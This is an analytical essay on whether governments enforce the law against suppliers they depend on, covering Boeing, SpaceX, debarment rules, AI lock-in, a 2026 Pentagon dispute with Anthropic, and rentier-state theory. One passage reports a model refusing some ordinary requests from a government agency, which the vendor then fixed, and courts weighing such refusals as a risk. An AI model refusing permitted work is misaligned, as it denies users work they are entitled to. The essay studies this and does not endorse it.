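Boeing's later criminal case arose from two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Prosecutors accused the company of deceiving safety regulators and settled in 2021 with a deferred prosecution agreement. In 2024 they said Boeing had broken the agreement. That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a further $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. A judge rejected the deal in December, partly over how the two sides would choose the monitor.

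In May 2025 the Justice Department, now under President Trump, dropped its demand for a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion and hire a compliance consultant. The judge dismissed the case in November, although he thought the agreement did not hold Boeing sufficiently accountable. Boeing kept its defence work throughout, and in March 2025 the Air Force chose it to build a new fighter, the F-47, under a contract reportedly worth more than $20 billion.

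A conviction would have given the Pentagon clear grounds for debarring Boeing, so fear of that outcome may have influenced prosecutors. But the government needed Boeing just as much in July 2024, when prosecutors were insisting on a guilty plea. By the following May, the administration had changed and, after the judge's ruling, prosecutors faced a possible trial. The case is better evidence that the Pentagon would not have debarred Boeing, since doing so would have left Lockheed as the only remaining bidder for the F-47.

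### The threat to SpaceX's contracts

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies to save money. One of them, SpaceX, launches most of the Pentagon's satellites and carries NASA's astronauts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that takes the astronauts to the International Space Station, then withdrew the threat within hours.

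The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA. The officials who ordered the review were looking for waste, so they had little reason to exaggerate the government's need for SpaceX. The agencies that supplied the answers may have had more reason to, since they would have had to find another launch provider if the contracts were canceled.

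The quarrel was over politics, not a breach of the law, and a government that could easily have cancelled the contracts could have punished a critic. Dependence protected SpaceX from an arbitrary threat, but it would presumably also protect it from a justified one. Musk also controls xAI, one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, so an official who wanted to exclude xAI would have to consider how he might respond through SpaceX's rocket launches.

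### Whether debarment is a punishment at all

Many contracting lawyers would say that punishment is the wrong standard for judging these cases. The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows agencies to exclude companies only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". On this reading, a company of any size that has dismissed the culprits and improved its controls should keep its contracts. *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?*, by Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that represents contractors, objects to using debarment as an additional penalty for past bribery.

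This explains much of what looks like leniency, including the end of BP's ban once it had agreed to reforms, because protection should depend on whether a company has reformed. It does not explain the waivers, which depend on whether anyone else can do the work. The army kept buying from Agility because it had no substitute, even though another part of the Pentagon, the Defense Logistics Agency, had suspended the company from new contracts.

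Congress can make exclusion a punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that some laws automatically exclude offenders as a penalty, which agencies generally cannot waive. But officials can avoid triggering such a rule. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Debarment Webinar Summary* (2024) notes that there are remarkably few debarments under labour laws that make them mandatory, and links this to debarred companies being less able to give workers their back pay. The Justice Department opposed mandatory debarment for foreign bribery, arguing that companies would stop reporting their own offences.

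If excluding a company from contracts only protects the government as a buyer, it is a poor substitute for fines and prosecutions. An AI executive who gave unlawful orders could expect the company to regain its contracts by replacing a few managers and hiring a monitor. The company might lose a year or two of new business, which could still hurt, but under the law that loss is not meant to match the offence.

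### How AI suppliers compare

AI suppliers resemble BP in some ways and SpaceX in others.

| | Military fuel | Satellite launches | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers | Many, at most sites | Very few | Several |
| What makes switching slow | Remote locations, special fuel | Rocket development and certification | Procedures, connected software, security approval |
| What the buyer still has if the supplier stops | Fuel in storage | Satellites already in orbit | Often nothing, if the model runs on the supplier's computers |

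AI suppliers are harder to punish than the debarment rules suggest. Those rules let existing contracts continue, but this protects the public only if the company cooperates. An excluded AI firm might retire the version of the model that an agency uses, or stop improving it, unless the contract forbids this or lets the agency take over the service (known as step-in rights).

The debarment rules may not even apply. The Pentagon buys some new technology through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from the usual purchasing regulations, and it used one for a $200 million contract with OpenAI in June 2025. *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule* reports that the officials who write the debarment rules declined to extend them to such agreements. An agency could still refuse to deal with an offender, but it would be freer to keep buying from one.

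Lock-in can also make customers less likely to detect breaches. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a customer who monitors an AI supplier so that it can obtain compensation or leave if something goes wrong. They divide the customer's power to do either by 1 + s, where s is the cost of switching, so the customer keeps half of that power when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9. A customer who can do little with evidence of harm spends less on looking for it, and the supplier then takes fewer precautions.

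In Burnat and Davidson's example, the risk of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. The supplier reduces it to 37% when the switching cost, s, is 9 and to 27% when s is 1. Combining the lower switching cost with strong independent audits eliminates the risk. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism matters for the model of enforcement, which treated the chance of detection, p, as separate from dependence. If Burnat and Davidson are right, a dependent government is both less likely to discover a breach and less willing to punish it. Audits by someone other than the customer would help with detection even where switching remained expensive.

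### What switching AI models costs

There is little direct evidence on whether governments punish contractors they cannot replace. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of companies building on AI models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. The low rate of switching could reflect lock-in, or suppliers improving their models quickly enough to keep customers happy.

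An office that changes models has to test its instructions again. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in the layout of an instruction, such as spacing and punctuation, could alter a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and that a layout that suited one model was often a poor choice for another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to such changes. Burnat and Davidson add that customers who have trained a supplier's model further on their own data and built tools around it may be unable to take this work with them.

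None of these sources reports how long it takes a government office to switch AI providers or how much switching costs. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the most informative case so far, but it involved classified systems, where security approval is especially slow. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters could probably switch in days.

Agencies could improve on this by recording how long each change of model took, how many staff hours it required, and how error rates changed. Researchers could also compare similar offenders that differ in how easily they can be replaced. This should be easier for contractors than for banks, because the American government already publishes how many companies bid for each contract. Researchers would also need data on cases that ended without an exclusion, because the public list of exclusions can't show whether irreplaceable suppliers tend to receive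 warning letters where others are suspended. Agencies sent 97 such letters to companies and individuals in fiscal year 2023.

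## What US action against AI firms in 2026 showed

The American government removed Anthropic's Claude from its offices in early 2026 despite depending on the model, which its armed forces were using in a war. But other suppliers were ready to replace Anthropic, nobody had accused the company of breaking a safety law, and a federal judge later found that officials had punished it for criticising them. In June the government also forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and that summer it opened a consumer protection inquiry that involved both Anthropic and OpenAI.

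### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It also signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, but when the dispute began Claude was still the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Slow vetting probably helps explain why the rivals' models were not yet available there.

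In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits on use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine finds and attacks targets by itself, or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government, not to companies.

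Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted every AI contract to permit "any lawful use" and said that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time whenever they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The two sides disagreed over the terms of sale, and neither based its position on a claim that the other had broken the law.

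### The order of 27 February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off if it refused. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Cutting off a supplier makes sense if the Pentagon can do without it, and compelling one makes sense if it can't, so Hegseth may not yet have known whether the Pentagon needed Anthropic.

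Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

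The phase-out lowered L, the public cost, because the Pentagon could go on using Claude while it prepared a replacement. It could do so safely because, as nobody disputed in Lin's court, Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. If Claude had run on Anthropic's own computers, the Pentagon would have relied for six months on the goodwill of a company it was punishing.

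A phase-out is less useful against a product that is doing harm now, because a government that believes a model is dangerous can hardly keep using it for months. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the appeal, notes that Anthropic raised a similar contradiction. The Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months but forbade its contractors to use it.

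Anthropic stood to lose far more than the $200 million agreement. It told Lin that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had asked how they would be affected. Much of this concern came from Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic, because thousands of ordinary companies sell to the military. Yet the ban also had the weakest legal basis of the measures. Lin found that the law Hegseth relied on let him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but not order other companies to boycott it.

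### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and each label went to a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Protecting the Pentagon's national security systems | Protecting information technology across federal agencies |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
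| Result | Lin struck the label down on 27 August | Two of three judges upheld the label on 25 September |
| Court's view of the government's motive | It was punishing public criticism | It was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. In his memo justifying the label, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits on use had been in place for two years without worrying the Pentagon. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair chance to respond. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports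 that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took the Pentagon's worry more seriously. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and such restrictions had led it to refuse requests from government users. The law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that this required no bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. Anthropic replied that it could not alter installed models, but the judges pointed out that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

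Lin had looked at one such refusal, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. A refusal like this could matter in a battle, but the Pentagon could test each version before adopting it, and Lin found nothing in the government's evidence to explain why such tests would not be enough.

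The rulings do not strictly conflict. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the rulings differ on why the government acted, which matters more here. Commentators also disagree. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary when Congress had described quite different threats.

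Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had apparently not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The government had already appealed against a temporary order that Lin issued in March. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, paused that appeal in April to wait for the D.C. Circuit, according to the legal news service MLex (2026).

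The war helped the government in court. In March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the label during the case. The judges refused in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing military purchases during a conflict. The war made them reluctant to interfere with the army leaders' decision that they could do without Anthropic's product, even though the army was using it.

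### How hard Claude was to replace

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Officials were therefore still estimating part of L after their leaders had decided to accept it.

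These exits show that an office can quickly drop a model it uses for general work, but they don't show how much the work suffered. The test was also brief, because Lin's temporary order suspended the ban on 26 March. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that her August ruling covered final decisions by eight civilian agencies to drop Anthropic. The ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

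Claude was harder to remove from classified systems. Early press reports estimated that removal would take several months. On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the work had moved and said he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He also called reliance on one model a mistake. Trump's six-month period had ended on 27 August, so the Pentagon was late even by Michael's account. In October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had missed its deadline. Palantir, which runs the Maven targeting system, said that the change had no operational impact.

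Some of these accounts can be reconciled. Vincent quotes Michael as saying that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago", so Palantir could have finished smoothly while other systems fell behind. It is unclear whether the 90% counts systems, users or tasks, and the last 10% may have been the hardest. Palantir and Michael also had obvious reasons to describe the change as painless. Error rates and staff hours from before and after the change would be more useful than their assurances, but nobody has published them.

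Users' opinions are weak evidence of how the models compare. Michael said that people on Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But that official was comparing a full commercial product with a restricted portal where users could not build agents, so the gap may have had nothing to do with the model.

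Private companies bore some of the cost too. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members were losing contracts and having to redesign products that contained Claude. One Anthropic partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. A government that counts only its own switching costs would miss these losses when it estimates L.

The government also turned to Anthropic for a newer product, Mythos, a model the company announced in April and was deploying for cybersecurity. News reports cited by Lin said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together, seven weeks after Trump had written, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Lin saw these talks as a sign that the government did not really think Anthropic was a saboteur.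 They also suggest that a government can replace a supplier's old product and still depend on that supplier if its next product has no good substitute.

### Export controls and the FTC

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. This was more drastic than a fine or a growth cap because it removed products that customers might already have been using. However, it lasted only 19 days, and older versions of Claude and rival models were still available. Government offices that had adopted either withdrawn model could have switched to these if their procedures worked with them.

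The restriction's short duration is hard to interpret. Officials may have settled whatever worried them, or they may have found the restriction too burdensome to continue. The first explanation would mean they could sustain it for as long as they needed, while the second would suggest a limit of about three weeks. The order also restricted products rather than penalising a proven offence, so it is better evidence of the state's power to interrupt a service than of its will to punish.

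The government found a less disruptive way to restrict OpenAI when it asked the company to limit the initial release of its model GPT-5.6, and the company did so. L is close to its lowest before a release, because no ministry has built its work around the model. An October analysis in Lawfare called the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Without such a requirement, the arrangement is an uncertain foundation for enforcement, because a company that agreed to one request in order to keep officials friendly might refuse a later one and ask what law required it to comply.

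The action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was closer to ordinary law enforcement. The FTC opened an inquiry in the summer and confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, and the agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

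These inquiries show that officials will investigate leading AI firms, including one the military relies on. They do not yet show whether the FTC would impose a harsh remedy, since a demand for documents does not interrupt anyone's service. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A forced design change would test the FTC's willingness much better than a subpoena, because it could alter a product that government offices use every day.

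### Whether dependence protected Anthropic

The case against the view that dependence makes government threats empty is fairly strong. The Pentagon had one leading model on its classified networks and was using it in a war, but expelled it anyway. The change took longer than planned, but no public evidence links it to a failed operation. Preparation helped only a little. The Pentagon had already signed contracts with rivals, but it did most of the work of making their models usable on classified networks after the threat.

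SpaceX, which officials found hard to do without, kept its contracts after the president's quarrel with Elon Musk in 2025. Anthropic had rivals that could do most of what it did, and it lost its military work. Replaceability may therefore have mattered even to a president who was willing to threaten both. (Musk also backed down quickly, whereas Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the two quarrels differed in other ways.)

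The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how the government would treat an indispensable firm. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. In the model of enforcement, L was probably low enough to bear. The dispute shows that people can overestimate L when a product has spread deeply through an organisation. Hegseth's alternative threat to compel supply suggests that, with no rival available, the government might have tried to keep the product rather than ban it.

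The government also had unusual reasons to act. R, the value of carrying out a penalty, included the satisfaction of defeating a company that had publicly refused the president and the chance of better terms from every other supplier. Lin thought the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it publicly. Officials who will accept heavy losses to defend their own authority may not accept them on behalf of patients whose records a firm has misused.

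The threat also failed to achieve its immediate aim. Anthropic knew the deadline and the penalty, and kept both of its limits. A credible threat can fail if its target would rather accept the penalty, and Anthropic's managers may have cared more about the limits than about the money. Or they may have expected a court to help them. In November the company went public in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever, so investors evidently did not think the label would ruin it.

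### The danger of retaliatory enforcement

A government that punishes critics as well as lawbreakers can weaken the law even when every penalty is severe. Deterrence depends on how much worse off a firm is when it breaks the law than when it obeys. Let b be the chance of punishment if the firm breaks the law, c the chance if it obeys, s its loss from the penalty and g its gain from the breach. The firm then obeys if

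(b − c) × s > g

Suppose a firm loses s = 10 if punished and gains g = 2 by breaking the law. If officials punish half of all breaches and never punish a firm that obeys, breaking the law adds 5 to the firm's expected loss, so it obeys. If the firm has annoyed the president and faces a 40% chance of punishment even when it obeys, breaking the law adds only (0.5 − 0.4) × 10 = 1. That is less than the gain of 2, so the firm breaks the law. A favourite of the president, who faces a 10% chance of punishment after a breach and none otherwise, also breaks the law, because doing so adds only 0.1 × 10 = 1 to its expected loss.

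Retaliation can also wrongly teach firms to give in to government demands. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That is the losing side's description, and the law does require a written finding that a court can review. But under the majority's reading, a supplier can't defend itself by showing that it was honest about its limits.

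The ruling matters particularly for obedient AI because a supplier that trains its model to refuse some orders now has reason to fear that officials will treat those refusals as a security risk. In this dispute the government was the principal, and it wanted a model with fewer limits on what it could order. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so a model could in theory still refuse unlawful ones. But it would sometimes have to judge legality from incomplete information, and the supplier could lose its contracts over one mistaken refusal during an operation. Suppliers might therefore prefer to sell a model that leaves the judgement to the user. Safety would then depend even more on whether the law could hold the government official giving the orders to account.

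A finding of retaliation also complicates later cases against the same firm. If the FTC found that Anthropic had deceived its customers, the company could cite Lin's ruling and argue that the administration was still retaliating. That defence would be less persuasive if the agency could show that it had treated OpenAI the same way for the same conduct.

### What would be a better test

In a more informative case, a supplier that a ministry could not replace for months would clearly breach a law that protects the public. The firm would have no public quarrel with the government, and the regulator would have to choose between a mild penalty and one that interrupted the service. Ideally, a second, easily replaced firm would have committed the same breach, so researchers could compare the penalties.

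The FTC's inquiries could come close to testing whether dependence weakens enforcement. OpenAI's models now run on Maven, while the Pentagon has been removing Anthropic's. If the FTC found similar deception at both companies and punished only Anthropic, the cause could be the government's dependence on OpenAI or the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A heavy penalty for OpenAI would be easier to interpret, because neither factor would explain it.

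Palantir would be an even harder test. The Pentagon changed the models inside Maven within months, but it has no replacement for Maven itself. If Palantir broke the law, officials could not move its work to a company that already had a product ready, as they did with Anthropic's.

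## Whether governments go easy on the industries that fund them

The Pentagon relied on Anthropic's product, but a government can also rely on a company's money without using anything it makes. Political scientists have studied this kind of dependence mainly in oil-producing countries, and several writers expect something similar once AI firms pay a large share of taxes. Yet many oil states took over the companies that funded them, which a timid government would be unlikely to do. Ireland, Delaware, California and South Korea are closer parallels, because each has relied on companies for taxes, fees, jobs or exports and left them in private hands.

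### The theory of the rentier state

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource and little from taxing its people. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, using it for states that receive large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from work.

Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, added that only a few people produce the rent and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue but employed no more than 3% of workers. Governments spent the money on public jobs, free services and favours. Kuwait, for example, bought land from leading families at prices that bore little relation to market value.

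According to the theory, a ruler who needs taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, who can ask for a say in government in return. A ruler with oil doesn't need to bargain. Beblawi thought that citizens who paid almost no tax therefore demanded less political participation. The political scientist John Waterbury, however, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy, although heavy taxes had caused revolts.

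### From oil to AI

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to AI and called the result the "intelligence curse". If AI replaces most workers, governments will collect less income tax and rely more on taxing AI companies and the businesses that use AI. Schools and hospitals will no longer pay for themselves by producing taxable workers, so governments will have less reason to fund them. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, which needs some workers and eventually runs out. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

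*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes three things that states get from their citizens: tax, people to staff the army and police, and people to write and apply the law. Each gives citizens some hold over the state even between elections, and AI could weaken all three at once. Sharing out AI profits would not restore that hold, because citizens would depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them.

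The comparison with oil is easy to overstate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Oman cut deaths in early childhood from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, still had 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

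### Neglecting citizens and deferring to companies

Arguments of this kind can confuse two claims. One is that a state will neglect its citizens if it does not need their taxes. The other is that it will defer to whoever controls the revenue. In the model of enforcement, neglect would lower R, the value to the government of carrying out a punishment, because officials would gain less from protecting, say, patients whose records a firm had misused. But neglect would not give the firm any power. A ruler who ignores the public may still crush a company that defies him, and may find it easier because fewer people can object. Deference is the claim that bears directly on enforcement, since it means that officials hold back from punishing the firm to avoid losing revenue.

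Beblawi allowed that the few people who controlled the rent might use their economic power to seize political power, or that politicians might take the rent from them. In oil, politicians usually won. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, recount that until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from non-Western countries' oil. In the 1970s almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets, and even governments reluctant to do so negotiated better terms.

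These governments took over the companies partly for the revenue, so financial dependence can be a reason to act against a firm. But success depended on timing. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, but the companies kept most of it off the world market, and in 1953 Britain and the United States backed a coup against the prime minister. By the 1970s, oil was scarcer, the exporters were cooperating, and buyers had few other suppliers. A seized AI firm would also be a less durable source of income than an oil field, because models and chips soon become outdated.

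### The statistical dispute over oil and democracy

Researchers have tested the claim about citizens much more thoroughly than the one about companies. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared how much 113 countries relied on oil exports between 1971 and 1997 with how democratic they were five years later, controlling for income, religion and earlier form of government. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy because of its oil. Countries that raised more of their revenue through ordinary taxes were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so taxation seemed to explain part of the effect but not most of it.

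Ross's measure of taxation is a poor guide to government dependence on AI firms because it counts taxes on company profits along with taxes on people. A government that got nearly all its revenue from taxing the profits of three AI firms would look like a normal taxing state in these data.

A more basic difficulty is that oil countries may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this by comparing each country with itself over time, using records going back to 1800. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as geography. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Ross had noticed the weakness himself, and reported in a footnote to the 2001 paper that the effect of oil stopped being statistically significant when he used a similar method.

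Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and allowed the effect of oil on democracy to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Haber and Menaldo had also pointed out that most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined grew more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that this shows little without a comparison to countries without oil, which made much more progress.

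Lall (2017) used multiple imputation, which fills each gap in the records with several plausible values, and the results supported Andersen and Ross. But *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) still describes a divided field in which findings vary by region. The regional differences matter here because many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe, and something other than a lack of oil may have helped them democratize.

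If Andersen and Ross are right, oil started to hinder democracy only when governments took the profits from the companies. A country where AI firms and their shareholders keep most of the profits would look more like an oil producer of the 1950s than like Saudi Arabia today. Companies richer and better organised than the government would be a greater danger there than a government that can ignore everyone.

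None of these studies examined whether governments went easy on oil companies. Researchers could test this by comparing fines for oil spills when the world oil price was high and when it was low. Most countries cannot influence the price, but it changes the share of their revenue that comes from oil. If regulators imposed smaller fines for similar spills whenever that share rose, dependence would be a likely cause.

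### Norway and Botswana

Norway had been an independent democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and a free press, when prospectors found its first big oil field in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and saves much of the money in a national fund. It has also enforced the law against Statoil, an oil company the state mostly owned. In 2003 the economic crime police searched Statoil's offices over payments to a consultant in Iran. The chairman and the chief executive resigned, and the company accepted a fine of 20 million kroner, about $3 million. The penalty never endangered oil production, so the case does not show what Norway would have done if punishing Statoil had meant losing revenue.

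Botswana is a less clear case of institutions coming first. It found diamonds in 1967, only a year after independence, although its village assemblies, where people could criticise their chiefs, were much older than the state. The government went into partnership with the mining company De Beers and obtained half of the joint business in the 1970s. It kept holding competitive elections. In 2023 the president threatened to end the partnership, and De Beers agreed to let the state sell a larger share of the diamonds. But the same party governed from independence until 2024, when voters removed it after diamond sales had slumped. This is consistent with rentier theory, which would predict that a ruling party is safest while the resource brings in money.

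*Oil discoveries and democracy* offers some support for the idea that early institutions protect a country. India and Colombia were already quite democratic before their peak of oil discoveries, and the discoveries had no significant effect on them. In nearly all the other countries studied, the discoveries lowered democracy scores by about 8% on average. But neither India nor Colombia lived mainly on oil. Kulveit and colleagues would also question how far such protection extends to AI, since courts and ministries work as they do partly because people staff them.

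### Ireland's largest taxpayers

Ireland is the best place to look for deference, because a few foreign companies pay a large part of its taxes. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026), a paper from the country's budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid 46% of corporation tax in 2024, about €13 billion. Two technology groups alone paid almost €11 billion. The three groups were Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, according to the Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026) puts the top three's share at 43% in 2025. Corporation tax made up almost a third of all Irish tax that year, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026) by Revenue, the Irish tax authority.

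The government has come to rely on this money for its spending. The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (2026) reports that the budget would be €11 billion in deficit without the part officials regard as a windfall.

Such concentration can give a company influence even if it never threatens to leave. Suppose that a penalty raises the chance that a firm will move its profits elsewhere by q, that the firm pays T in tax each year, and that officials look N years ahead. The revenue they can expect to lose is then

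q × T × N

If punishing a firm that pays the government €5 billion a year raised its chance of leaving by one percentage point, the expected loss over ten years would be 0.01 × €5 billion × 10 = €0.5 billion. If a hundred firms each paid €50 million instead, the government would collect the same total, but the expected loss from punishing one of them would be only €5 million. Firms can also move profits faster than factories. Cronin warns that changes in US tax and trade policy could affect where these groups locate, even though their Irish operations are well established.

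### The Apple tax case

In August 2016 the European Commission found that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid through two tax rulings, in 1991 and 2007. It told Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple, nearly twice the country's total corporation tax receipts that year. Ireland did not want the money and challenged the decision in court alongside Apple. They won in 2020 but lost on appeal in September 2024. The case added almost €11 billion to Irish corporation tax receipts that year.

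Ireland seems to have opposed collecting Apple's back taxes to protect later revenue and its reputation among foreign investors, as the theory of deference would predict. A government that cared only about that year's budget would have taken the money. The Commission's decision also quotes notes from a meeting before the 1991 tax ruling, at which Apple's adviser mentioned that the company was the largest employer around Cork. If dependence influenced that ruling, it was probably dependence on jobs, since Apple then paid Ireland little tax.

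But Irish officials may have believed that Apple's tax rulings were lawful, and in 2020 a European court agreed with them. The best evidence would be comparable rulings for companies that employed few people. If Ireland had let those companies calculate their profits the same way, Apple's importance as an employer would explain much less of its treatment.

### Ireland's data regulator

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of the European Union's privacy cases against them. The commission must show its draft decisions to regulators in other countries, who can object. If they cannot agree, a European board settles the dispute. Officials whose governments do not rely on the company's taxes therefore review the same case and the same evidence.

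| Case against Meta | Irish regulator's proposed fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's use of data for advertising, January 2023 | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

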